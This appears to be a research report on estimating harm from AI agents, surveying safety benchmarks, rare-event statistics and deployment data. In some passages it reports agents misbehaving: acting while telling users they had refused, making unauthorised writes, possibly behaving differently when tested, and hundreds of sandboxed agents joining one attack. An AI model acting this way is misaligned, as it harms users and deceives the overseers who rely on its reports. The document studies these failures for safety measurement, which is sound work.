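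*Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) has 2,000 cases in 349 simulated environments, some reworked from ToolEmu and five other collections and some new. A small model trained for the purpose labels each run safe or unsafe. Of the 16 agents tested, all from 2024 or earlier, Claude 3 Opus did best, behaving safely in 59.8% of cases. This includes cases in which the agent has no tools and only has to avoid writing something harmful. In the cases with tools, Claude 3 Opus scored 53.2%.

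The scores varied widely by type of mistake. On average, the agents behaved safely in 63% of cases where the danger was a wrong setting, such as overly broad file permissions, but in only 18% of cases where the request left out essential information, such as which of several people named John should get an email. The benchmark also includes harmful omissions, such as failing to raise the alarm during a fire, which a check of the agent's writes would miss.

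*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on working software that they can damage, including a command line, a browser and local copies of websites for sharing files and code. In some of the 356 tasks, the user or a simulated colleague has bad intentions, so the results mix accidents with misuse. A program checks each run's final state for damage, and GPT-4.1 separately grades the whole run and can also flag unsafe attempts that failed. The unsafe rates exclude the many runs that ended before the agent reached the danger, often because it could not log in or navigate a website.

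| Model | Never reached the danger | Unsafe according to GPT-4.1, of the rest | Damage in the final state, of the rest | Unsafe according to GPT-4.1, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 49% | 49% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 35% | 53% | 52% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 66% | 33% | 36% |
| o3-mini | 43% | 73% | 32% | 41% |

The two graders rank the models in nearly opposite orders. o3-mini is the worst of the four according to GPT-4.1 and the best according to the final state of the software, probably because it attempted more unsafe actions but completed fewer of them. An estimate of pₜ, the chance of an error, should include failed attempts, while the final state is closer to the harm that occurred. Dividing one column by the other does not give uₜ, because the program can't detect harmful text and GPT-4.1 misses some damage.

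OS-Harm (2025), a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, covers deliberate misuse, instructions planted by attackers, and misbehaviour by the model itself. Only the last is accidental harm. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) leaves out attackers. It started with 40 desktop tasks that its agent could already complete, kept the wording of each request, and changed the contents of the computer so that a convenient shortcut would break a safety condition but a safe way to finish remained. The agent completed all 45 modified tasks, but completed 17 of them (38%) unsafely. With so few tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 52%.

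The same study tested models that review each action before it runs. The best reviewer correctly classified 80% of 324 isolated actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. When it supervised full runs, the number of unsafe completions fell only from 17 to 15. A reviewer's accuracy on isolated actions is therefore not a reliable basis for estimating how much harm it prevents.

In SABench, the collection of office tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised write, but the rate varied widely between models. It was 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two models reached the user's goal about equally often (86% and 91%). Unauthorised writes were about twice as common when the target belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another tool. In half of the runs with an unauthorised write, somebody outside the workspace could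 see its effect. SABench does not grade severity, and this visibility measure is the closest it comes to grading reversibility.

### Success only within the rules

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, attach written rules to 375 tasks in three business web applications. There are 3,057 rules, or about eight per task. One tells the agent to ask before it deletes a customer record, and another forbids it to invent a missing bank account number. The main score is completion under policy:

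Completion under policy = tasks completed without breaking any rule / all tasks

Three agents built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed an average of 24.3% of the tasks, and 15.0% without breaking a rule, so 38% of the completed tasks involved at least one violation. The share completed without breaking a rule fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while the overall completion rate hardly changed. These figures count a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded, so the completion rates for a single attempt would be lower. Each agent completed only 2% to 5% of tasks without breaking a rule on all three attempts.

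This score suits a buyer who wants to know how much acceptable work an agent can do. It is a poor measure of harm because, like any score for task success, it gives every failed run zero. It also penalizes opening a forbidden page as heavily as deleting a customer's records. A small gap between completion and completion under policy doesn't prove that an agent is safe. The agent WebVoyager completed 12.8% of tasks overall and 10.3% within the rules, and Levy and colleagues say the gap is small because the agent rarely got far enough for the rules to apply.

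The second measure, the risk ratio, is closer to what a harm estimate needs. It divides the number of violations of one kind by the number of rules of that kind, so it measures failures per opportunity. But it counts every rule as an opportunity, even if the agent never reached the page where the rule applied. The ratio will therefore be too low for an agent that often gets stuck early.

### Knowing when not to act

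*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each task that an agent should refuse or ask about with a nearly identical one that it should carry out, so that an agent can't score well by refusing everything. The two tasks differ by one change to the request, the tools or the data, and the agent has to handle both correctly to get credit. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random scores at most 25% on average.

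Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, got both tasks right in 59.5% of the 263 pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same. On average, the models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should carry out, but only 59% of those they should not. They were no more likely to hold back when a task would change something outside the agent than when it only involved getting information.

On the tasks where the agent should hold back, the benchmark checks both the log of its actions and its final reply. The combinations differ in how much danger they pose:

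| What the agent did | What it told the user | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Held back | That it was refusing or needed an answer | 59.9% |
| Held back | Nothing about refusing | 17.8% |
| Acted | Nothing about refusing | 19.7% |
| Acted | That it had refused | 2.6% |

The last row covers 115 runs, 98 of them on tasks that involved a change outside the agent. Those 98 are about 4% of all runs on such tasks. For GPT-5.1 the share was 10%. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which would have left the user without a seat. A false claim of refusal also makes it more likely that an error takes effect without being repaired, because a user who believes that nothing happened has no reason to check.

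When the reason to stop appeared only during the run, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already given the agent that reason. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

In other cases the tool's output leaves out the information. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do something irreversible to a named record, such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. Two reservations matched the name, so the agent should have asked which one the user meant. They varied what the search returned and measured how often the agent went ahead. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6.

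| What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only reservation that exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a count of two matches | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

The newest models always investigated when the search gave any count of a second record. Without a count, they acted as readily as if no second record existed. Better reasoning could not have helped, because the search gave them no sign of the second record.

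To test this in a realistic setting, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer to τ-bench's retail tasks, with the same name and zip code as the customer making the request. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and the two newest models tested did so in about a fifth. This never happened when the search returned the right customer first. They then changed the search to require the customer's street and return an account only if the street matched. With this search, agents could not change the wrong account if the customer was truthful, and they completed as many tasks as they had without the second customer.

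An operator could multiply the 25% rate by how often such collisions occur. If one customer in 1,000 shares a name and zip code with another, and the search puts the wrong customer first in half of those cases, one conversation in 8,000 would include a write to the wrong account. The rate applies only to a search tool that returns a single match. The study found that most lookup tools with a limit allow at least ten records, which would show both customers.

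Looking something up can also be the mistake. Opening a message may send a read receipt, and a laboratory test may use up the only sample. Such actions are writes, whatever the tool is called. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) used short stories about time travel to test whether agents notice when a lookup would be a mistake. The agent can read records and then travel back to change the past, but it can't change anything it has read about. In 30 of the 60 stories, the best plan leaves one particular record unread.

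Claude Sonnet 5.5 read that record in 56% of runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28% and DeepSeek Flash in 4%. Sonnet succeeded in 67% of runs, while the best possible plan would have succeeded in 91%. Sonnet understood the rule, since it played almost perfectly when reading had no consequences and usually recognised afterwards that its change would fail. Adding a note under every record, warning that reading it could make some changes impossible, cut Sonnet's 56% reading rate to 1%.

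The scoring method could apply to real deployments, although these rates don't apply to any. A program calculates the best action at every step and how much each wrong action lowers the chance of success, which gives the size of each mistake as well as the total number. The method works only in worlds small enough to calculate completely, so an operator could apply it to a short, well-defined procedure but not to open-ended work.

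### Why misuse tests answer a different question

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 tasks in which the user openly asks for something malicious. In one, the user asks the agent to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. A program checks whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and emailed the right address, and a model checks whether the email asks for the passport. The agent can earn partial credit, and refusing lowers its score.

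A high score therefore means the agent was willing to help a criminal and able to do it. An agent that emails the wrong address gets a lower, and so better, score on AgentHarm, but the same mistake would count against it in a test of accidental harm. An agent that refuses every criminal request may still delete a customer's database by mistake, and the PocketOS agent had received no malicious request.

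A harm estimate should have a separate term for misuse that combines how often users make harmful requests, how often the agent complies, and how much damage it then does. OpenAgentSafety and Agent-SafetyBench include tasks with malicious users as well as tasks with benign ones, so an analyst who wants the rate of accidents should leave out the tasks with malicious users.

### Inputs for a harm estimate

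Estimating harm requires the number of errors per step or per write, the number of opportunities for harm, a severity grade, and repeated runs of the same task to show how much results vary. Few benchmarks provide more than two of these four.

| Benchmark | Smallest unit scored | Risky opportunities | Severity or reversibility | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Run | Not counted | No | No |
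| OpenAgentSafety | Run | Counts runs that reached the danger | No | No |
| OSGuard | Action | Built into each task | No | No |
| SABench | Write | Built into each task | Marks effects that outsiders can see | No |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Rule | Counts rules | No | 3 |
| AgentAbstain | Action and reply | Built into half of the tasks | No | No |
| τ-bench with the Princeton grades | Run | Not counted | Three levels of severity | Yes |
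| Zhang's time-travel stories | Step | Known at every step | Loss in the chance of success | 12 |

Only the time-travel stories have an entry in every column, and their losses are fictional. For office work, SABench is the easiest to extend because the logs of its runs have been released. An analyst could use them to count all the writes, calculate an error rate per write, and grade the severity of the unauthorised writes.

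### Why the rates do not carry over to deployment

Researchers need failures to study, so they choose situations in which agents are likely to fail. Chen and colleagues searched for such situations to build VeriHarm-Bench. One model made a small edit to an ordinary coding task, and another model attempted the edited task. If the attempt failed or did no harm, the first model revised the edit, making at most five proposals. The team kept only the 1,046 edits that had led the second model to complete the task and cause harm, then selected the best 150.

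Newer agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, then completed 95% of these tasks, and in 58% of all runs they both completed the task and caused the harm. The search had not used any of these agents, so the result shows that weaknesses found in weaker models persist in stronger ones. It can't show how often ordinary coding requests lead to harm, because the search discarded attempts in which nothing went wrong. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* also searched for harmful cases. Its instructions are to collect any run that scores at least 50 out of 100, which includes partly harmful behaviour.

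The developers' tests, described earlier, show how much the choice of situations matters. OpenAI's test of Operator on typical requests found a rate of about 5% for the more serious errors, while Anthropic's simulation of a real break-in found a rate of roughly 80% for severely harmful actions. The tests used different models, but they also measured different things, because Anthropic's figure covers only an agent already in a situation known to cause harm.

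A sandbox gives no information about Lₜ because nobody suffers the loss. It also lacks the people who might prevent that loss. In ST-WebAgentBench, a simulated user approves every request for confirmation, so the benchmark can measure whether an agent asks, but not how often a real user would refuse and stop the mistake.

Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which could bias the results in either direction. They might be more careful than in real use, or less careful because nothing real is at stake. The second possibility may explain why the newer models in Anthropic's simulation took harmful actions only after identifying it as a simulation.

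Graders also make mistakes. On 200 runs from Agent-SafetyBench, GPT-4o agreed with the human label 75.5% of the time, and the specially trained judge 91.5%. If each judge is as accurate on safe runs as on unsafe ones, and each reports that 20% of runs are unsafe, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a true rate of about 14% for the trained judge. For GPT-4o, the true rate could be zero, since it would wrongly flag 24.5% of safe runs.

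Programs also make mistakes, mostly by checking too little. Owiredu-Ashley found that one defence had a reported attack success rate of 0%, even though the agent still took an action outside its proper scope, because the benchmark did not check for that effect. Model judges and programs miss different things, so it helps to use both. For Claude Sonnet 4, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that in 15% of tasks the model judge rated the run safe when the program had detected damage.

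### What a 20% unsafe rate means

Suppose an agent behaves unsafely in 20% of the runs on a benchmark of 200 tasks, and the grading is accurate. This shows that the agent can fail in the ways the benchmark covers, and does so too often for the failures to be flukes. The figure can also be used to compare two agents on the same tasks, or the same agent with and without a safeguard. Small differences mean little, though, because they could easily be chance, as they could if a second agent scored 15% on a separate set of 200 tasks.

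The 20% does not mean that one in five runs in deployment will be unsafe. If every benchmark task contains one dangerous situation, 20% is a rate per situation, and the rate per run depends on how many such situations the agent meets:

| Dangerous situations in deployment | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| One in every 500 runs | 1 in 2,500 |
| One in every run | 1 in 5 |
| Ten in every run | 9 in 10 |

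(The last row assumes that the ten outcomes are independent.)

The benchmark rate could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in deployment. All three rows also assume that the agent responds to real situations as it did to the test, with the same tools and instructions. Changing either can make a large difference. In the reservation test, earlier models acted 54% of the time despite a count of two matches. Adding one line to the instructions that limited the agent to what the user's words authorised cut this to 9%.

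An unsafe action also doesn't necessarily cause harm. A benchmark that labels runs only as safe or unsafe would give the same score to an agent whose 20% consisted of unwanted comments on internal tickets and one whose 20% consisted of payments to the wrong account.

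## Estimating rare harms and scaling them to deployment

The worst harms may be too rare to appear in any benchmark. An operator who has seen none in testing still has to estimate how many will occur in deployment, where agents may complete more runs in a day than the whole test contained.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes n independent runs without causing harm. If its true harm rate is h per run, the chance of this is (1 − h)ⁿ, or about e^(−hn), which falls to about 5% when hn reaches 3. A harm rate above 3/n would have produced at least one harm in more than 95% of sets of n runs, so 3/n is the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

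| Clean runs | Harm rate they leave room for | Harms per day at that rate, with a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The true rate could be far below the limit, or even zero, so the limit is not an estimate of it. A single harm in the test raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If the operator then changes the agent to prevent that harm, the earlier runs tested a different version, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

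Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier than that, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, and would take the same fleet 400 years. For an agent that causes harm in 1 in a million runs, the same precision would require about 96 million runs.

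The rule of three also assumes that the test resembles deployment and that somebody notices every harm. If the checks catch only half of all harms, the limit doubles to 6/n. A test's setup can also hide harms. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* rebuilt reported incidents as 108 simulations and ran five current models on them. In 51 of the simulations, no model caused the harm, although with so few runs of each, the true rate could still have been 11% to 20%. Older or weaker models caused the harm in 23 of these 51. Allowing more turns or restoring a detail from the original report produced it in another 16.

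### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A test can help predict failures that never happened in it, because some tasks come closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt would show an unwanted behaviour, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical. It found that the highest probability in a set of prompts grows predictably with the size of the set. If p is that highest probability, −log(p) shrinks by about the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The method fits this trend to the ten highest probabilities in a sample and extends it to larger sets.

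Suppose that an analyst measures an agent's failure rate on 1,000 tasks. The worst task fails once in 1,000 attempts and the tenth worst once in 10,000, which is roughly what one would expect of the worst task in a set of 100. The exponent has gone from 4 to 3, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by three quarters:

| Number of tasks | Chance of failure on the worst task |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
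| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% |

Running each of the 1,000 tasks once would probably have produced no failures at all.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, and 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a deployment would show the behaviour. Those forecasts, made from 1,000 prompts, were typically off by a factor of about 20. That is too imprecise for an insurer, but it can help a developer tell whether a failure is a remote possibility or almost certain to happen in the first week.

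The largest deployments in these experiments were 1,000 times the size of the test, and the prompts came from the same source in both. The method can also miss a failure whose cause is unrelated to that of the other failures. If one task in a million triggers a bug that the other tasks don't, the ten worst cases in a small sample won't reflect it.

Rare failures are harder to measure in agents. Jones and colleagues could often compute a probability directly from the model because they looked for one specific harmful text. An agent's run also depends on what its tools return, so measuring a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 on one task could take tens of thousands of full runs. Saving the state just before a risky write and sampling only the next step many times takes less compute, but it misses errors that began earlier in the run.

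### Sampling where harm is more likely

Most runs in a direct test provide very little information about rare harms. According to *SCARCE* (2026), measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million trials. Several methods reduce the number of trials needed by making the failure more common in the sample and then correcting the estimate to account for this.

An analyst can estimate the rate of a rare harm by dividing it into stages that are each fairly common. Suppose an agent looks for credentials outside its task in 1 run in 100. In 1 in 100 of those runs it finds a token with too much authority, and in 1 in 100 of those it uses the token to delete something. The harm rate is then 1 in a million. If the software can save runs that reach one stage and restart from them, the analyst can estimate each stage's rate from 10,000 attempts. The product of the three rates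 would have a relative standard error of about 17% if the restarted runs were independent. Direct sampling would need about 33 million runs for the same precision.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method without fixed stages. The software uses a model's internal activity to estimate which half-finished answers are heading towards the rare event, and shifts sampling effort to those. Fixed stages measure only one route to the harm. The three stages in the example would miss cases where an agent destroys the database with a badly written migration script.

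Another method is to test risky situations more often than they occur. Suppose one deployment run in 1,000 gives the agent access to production data. The analyst tests 2,000 runs with access and finds 20 harms, then tests 2,000 without access and finds none. The runs with access have a harm rate of 1%, so they add 1 in 100,000 to the overall rate. But by the rule of three, the harm rate for runs without access could be as high as 1 in 670. Those runs make up 99.9% of the total, so the overall rate could be about 150 times the estimate. More testing of the risky runs would hardly narrow this gap. The operator needs a good reason to believe that ordinary runs can't cause the harm at all, such as permissions that keep production data out of reach.

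To use the results from the rebuilt incidents, an operator would likewise need to know how often such hazards occur in deployment. The five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs that contained the original hazard, such as a test suite connected to the live database, and in at most 1% of runs without it. If one deployment run in 10,000 contained such a hazard, that would mean about 2 to 3 harms per 100,000 runs. The 1 in 10,000 is a guess, because nobody has measured how common these hazards are.

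The analyst can also alter the model so that it fails more often, then weight each harmful run by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 50 of 1,000 altered runs cause harm, and each of those 50 is 1,000 times less likely under the real model, the estimated harm rate is 5% divided by 1,000, or 1 in 20,000.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to language models and describes how it can go wrong. If the altered model hardly ever fails in some way that the real model does, most samples miss that kind of failure. When one does include it, its weight is so large that it dominates the estimate. Weights are harder to control over long runs because each run's weight is the product of the probability ratios (real model to altered model) at every step. If the altered model is 10% more likely than the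 real one to take each of 100 steps, the run's weight is about 1/14,000.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability. None of these calculations can therefore be based on a failure that a tester found by searching for it.

### Near misses

Near misses, or errors that almost caused harm, are much more common than harms, so safety managers have long used them as warnings. For an agent, they include a deletion that permissions blocked and a payment to the wrong account that a person declined to approve.

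Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, wrote in 1931 that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the small accidents at the base would reduce the large ones at the top in proportion.

Critics object that Heinrich's records have not survived, so nobody can check the ratio, and that later studies found very different ratios in different kinds of work. A more serious objection is that small and large accidents often have different causes. In 2005 a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled with fuel, leading to an explosion that killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken lower rates of injuries, such as those from slips and falls, for evidence that the industrial processes at its US refineries were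 safe.

Data on coding agents support the critics. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* analyses 20,574 real sessions and finds 1,372 cases in which an agent damaged a system and the user objected. Only 11 of them were hard to reverse. The overall ratio of easily reversed to hard-to-reverse damage is 124 to 1, but it depends heavily on what the agent damaged:

| What the agent damaged | Easily reversed | Hard to reverse | Ratio |
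|---|---|---|---|
| Code or the state of the task | 1,039 | 1 | 1,039 to 1 |
| The wider project, such as a live deployment | 250 | 4 | 63 to 1 |
| The software environment | 28 | 1 | 28 to 1 |
| Systems outside the project | 44 | 5 | 9 to 1 |

The ratios are rough because there are only 11 severe cases, but a developer who eliminated all damage to code would prevent three quarters of the easily reversed cases and only one of the severe ones.

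A near miss is a better guide when the same action would have caused the harm if a particular safeguard had failed. Suppose an agent mistakenly tries to delete production data in 1 run in 10,000, and the permission system fails to block 1 attempt in 1,000. The harm rate is then 1 in 10 million runs. Confirming that rate from full runs alone would take 30 million runs without a deletion. But the operator can estimate the rate of attempts from blocked calls in the logs and test the permission system with 3,000 scripted attempts. The calculation fails if agents respond to a refusal by looking for a workaround, because the scripted attempts don't do that.

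### Harms that arrive together

A harm that occurs in 1 run in a million would happen about once every three years at a company with 1,000 runs a day, and about once a day at a company with a million. For this reason, Dorman and Gillman (2026) expect events that nobody saw during development to become prominent in deployment (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*).

Multiplying the harm rate by the number of runs gives the right average number of harms even if the harms are not independent, but the number on any particular day can be far from that average. Copies of one model share its flaws, so a change to a popular web service or a new model version can cause the same mistake in thousands of runs at once. Suppose two companies each have a million runs a day and average one harm a day. At one, the harms are independent, while at the other, a shared flaw causes 1,000 harms on about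 one day in 1,000 and none on other days.

| | Independent harms | Harms from a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average harms per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of 30 days without harm | Practically zero | 97% |
| Worst day in three years | 5 or 6 harms | Probably 1,000 harms |

After 30 clean days, the second company could apply the rule of three to its 30 million runs and conclude that its harm rate is below 1 in 10 million, when the true average is ten times higher. The independent unit here is the day, and 30 clean days rule out only a daily chance of disaster above 10%. The same problem affects test results. If 3,000 clean runs consist of 100 tasks repeated 30 times each, and an agent that fails a task fails it every time, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3%, not 0.1%.

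Agents can also influence one another. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a summary of an inquiry with METR, reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in supposedly separate sandboxes joined a single attack. An analyst who assumed the agents were independent would have considered this practically impossible.

In ordinary use the dependence is weaker but still measurable. Among the coding sessions, 52% had a failure when the previous session in the same repository had a visible one, compared with 34% when it did not. This may be because some repositories are harder than others, but anyone estimating the uncertainty would still have to group the sessions by repository.

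Each harm can also be worse when many happen at once. A hosting company that can restore one customer's database over a weekend may need weeks to restore a thousand. An operator should therefore estimate the loss from a day with many harms separately, rather than multiply the loss from one harm by their number.

### Targets in other industries

Aviation regulators set the best-known target for rare disasters. On large passenger aircraft, each type of catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such system-caused accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so the limit for each is one per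 billion hours.

If an operator had a million one-hour agent runs a day, a harm with a rate of one per billion hours would occur about once in three years. Testing could not realistically confirm a rate that low, because the rule of three would require 3 billion hours without the harm. Aircraft makers rely instead on analysis and backup systems. Three systems that each fail once in 1,000 hours would all fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, if they fail independently.

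Software failures are often correlated. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. If a second copy of a language model reviews the first one's actions, it is likely to share even more of its mistakes, so multiplying their error rates would make the pair look much safer than it is.

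Industrial plants use safety integrity levels, which the international standard IEC 61508 defines. A level applies to one safety function, such as a valve that closes when the pressure gets too high. For functions that act only when needed, the levels are:

| Level | Failures allowed when the function is needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
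| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

For agents, this is a more practical model than the aviation target because operators can test a safeguard far more easily than they can test for the harm it prevents. The permission system's failure rate of once in 1,000 attempts would be at the boundary between levels 2 and 3. The standard also sets requirements for how engineers design and maintain the function, so the failure rate alone would not qualify the system for either level.

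Driverless cars offer the closest model for reporting harm after deployment. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its driverless mileage and its crash rates per million miles at several levels of severity. These include crashes with any reported injury, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes with a serious injury or worse. Waymo compares each rate with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. Separate levels are useful because some rates become measurable long before others, as the national figures in Kalra and Paddock show:

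| Outcome | Rate per 100 million miles, human drivers | Miles without one needed to show a rate no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |

Waymo has driven well over 100 million miles without a driver, which is enough to compare its injury crash rate with that of human drivers with some confidence, but not its death rate. A low injury rate makes a low death rate more plausible but doesn't prove it, for the same reason that Heinrich's triangle can mislead.

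### Harm rates from real agent use

No comparable figures exist for agents in general, but several sources from 2026 each supply part of one. The coding sessions come closest to a harm rate per run. They included 11 episodes of hard-to-reverse damage in 20,574 sessions, or about 1 in 1,900 (95% interval about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,700, if the episodes were independent). The developers had chosen to make their sessions public and were usually present to stop mistakes. The count also omits damage that nobody complained about in the chat.

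Classification errors could matter even more. GPT-5.4 graded the severity of each episode, and its grades matched the experts' in 64% of a sample of 100. If just 1% of the 1,361 other cases of damage were severe but wrongly labelled as easily reversed, the number of severe episodes would rise from 11 to 25.

OpenAI has tested whether a developer can forecast such rates before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. After the release, they compared these rates with the real ones. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, although for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst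 forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2.

These rates cover misbehaviour in chat, most of which probably harmed nobody. Agents are harder to simulate because their tools have to respond realistically. The team tried this with about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees, using another model to imitate the tools. When that model had access to the original run, the code and past tool results, a model judge could hardly tell the simulation from real work. Simulation still cannot reliably detect rare disasters. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million, with a chance of about 10%.

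OpenAI also monitors its own coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor checked tens of millions of runs over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. If there were 20 million runs, the rule of three would put the rate of top-level alerts below about 1 in 7 million. The rate of actual events could be higher if the monitor misses some. OpenAI reserves the top level for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, so the lack of top-level alerts doesn't measure how often an agent deletes the wrong files by accident.

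Collections of incidents count harms but not runs, so they can't give a harm rate on their own. One study that reconstructed incidents found 63 eligible ones first reported in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total would be 2.6 times the 2025 total. If the number of runs grew by more than that factor, incidents per run fell. Incidents without an attacker rose faster, from 13 to 77, but journalists and users may also have become more likely to report them.

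In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, written for the security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) narrowed 7,246 reports to 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system did damage without an attacker. They attribute the sharp rise since December 2025 to agents gaining more freedom to act, but greater use alone could produce the same rise. They acknowledge that their sources favour public and dramatic cases. They also report 65 deletions in the text but 69 in the chart.

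Unlike these collections, Anthropic's sample provides a denominator. About 8,000 of its tool calls appeared irreversible, but Anthropic did not check how many were mistakes. Even if someone had checked them all and found none, the error rate for irreversible actions could still be as high as 1 in 2,700 by the rule of three. Companies that run agents could produce a better figure by logging every write by type and recording each confirmed harm with its severity and the write that caused it.

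## A full conversion with numbers

No published study supplies every number needed to turn error rates into harm rates, so all the inputs in this example are invented. A company uses an agent to book business trips. Each run books one trip in 60 steps:

| Kind of step | Example | Steps per run | Error rate | Loss per harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Looking up the traveller's dates | 48 | 1% | None directly |
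| Reversible write | Editing a draft itinerary | 8 | 0.5% | $1 |
| Compensable write | Reserving a room with a cancellation fee | 3 | 0.5% | $20 |
| Irreversible write | Buying a non-refundable ticket | 1 | 0.2% | $500 |

The three kinds of write follow Zhai and colleagues' definitions. One step in 60 (1.7%) is irreversible, about twice the share Anthropic found among its customers' tool calls.

In a direct write error, the agent has the right information but makes the wrong write. The example assumes that the booking software or the traveller stops half of these before they take effect. It also assumes that one read error in ten reaches a write uncorrected, as when the agent misreads a date and then books the wrong day. Of these, 60% affect a reversible write, 30% a compensable one and 10% the ticket purchase. The example assumes that they all take effect, because each booking matches the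 agent's information and nothing about it looks wrong.

Following each error along its possible paths is a simple form of event tree analysis. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes how engineers use this method for accidents such as a reactor losing its coolant, assigning a probability to each point where a safeguard could work or fail. *Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of User-Testing of Health Professionals’ Guidelines* is a close precedent from medicine. It uses a decision tree to estimate patient harm and costs from 11 types of error with injected medicines.

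### Harms per 1,000 runs

An original error is one that no earlier error caused. If errors are independent, the chance that a run contains at least one is

1 − 0.99⁴⁸ × 0.995¹¹ × 0.998 = 41.7%

On average, 1,000 runs contain 480 read errors and 57 direct write errors. Applying the formula by action class gives these harms per 1,000 runs:

| Kind of harm | From direct write errors | From read errors | Total |
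|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 40 × 50% = 20 | 480 × 10% × 60% = 28.8 | 48.8 |
| Compensable | 15 × 50% = 7.5 | 480 × 10% × 30% = 14.4 | 21.9 |
| Irreversible | 2 × 50% = 1 | 480 × 10% × 10% = 4.8 | 5.8 |
| All | 28.5 | 48 | 76.5 |

About one error in seven does harm. Of the 5.8 irreversible harms, 4.8 began as read errors. Only 1% of read errors reach the ticket purchase, but there are many more reads than purchases.

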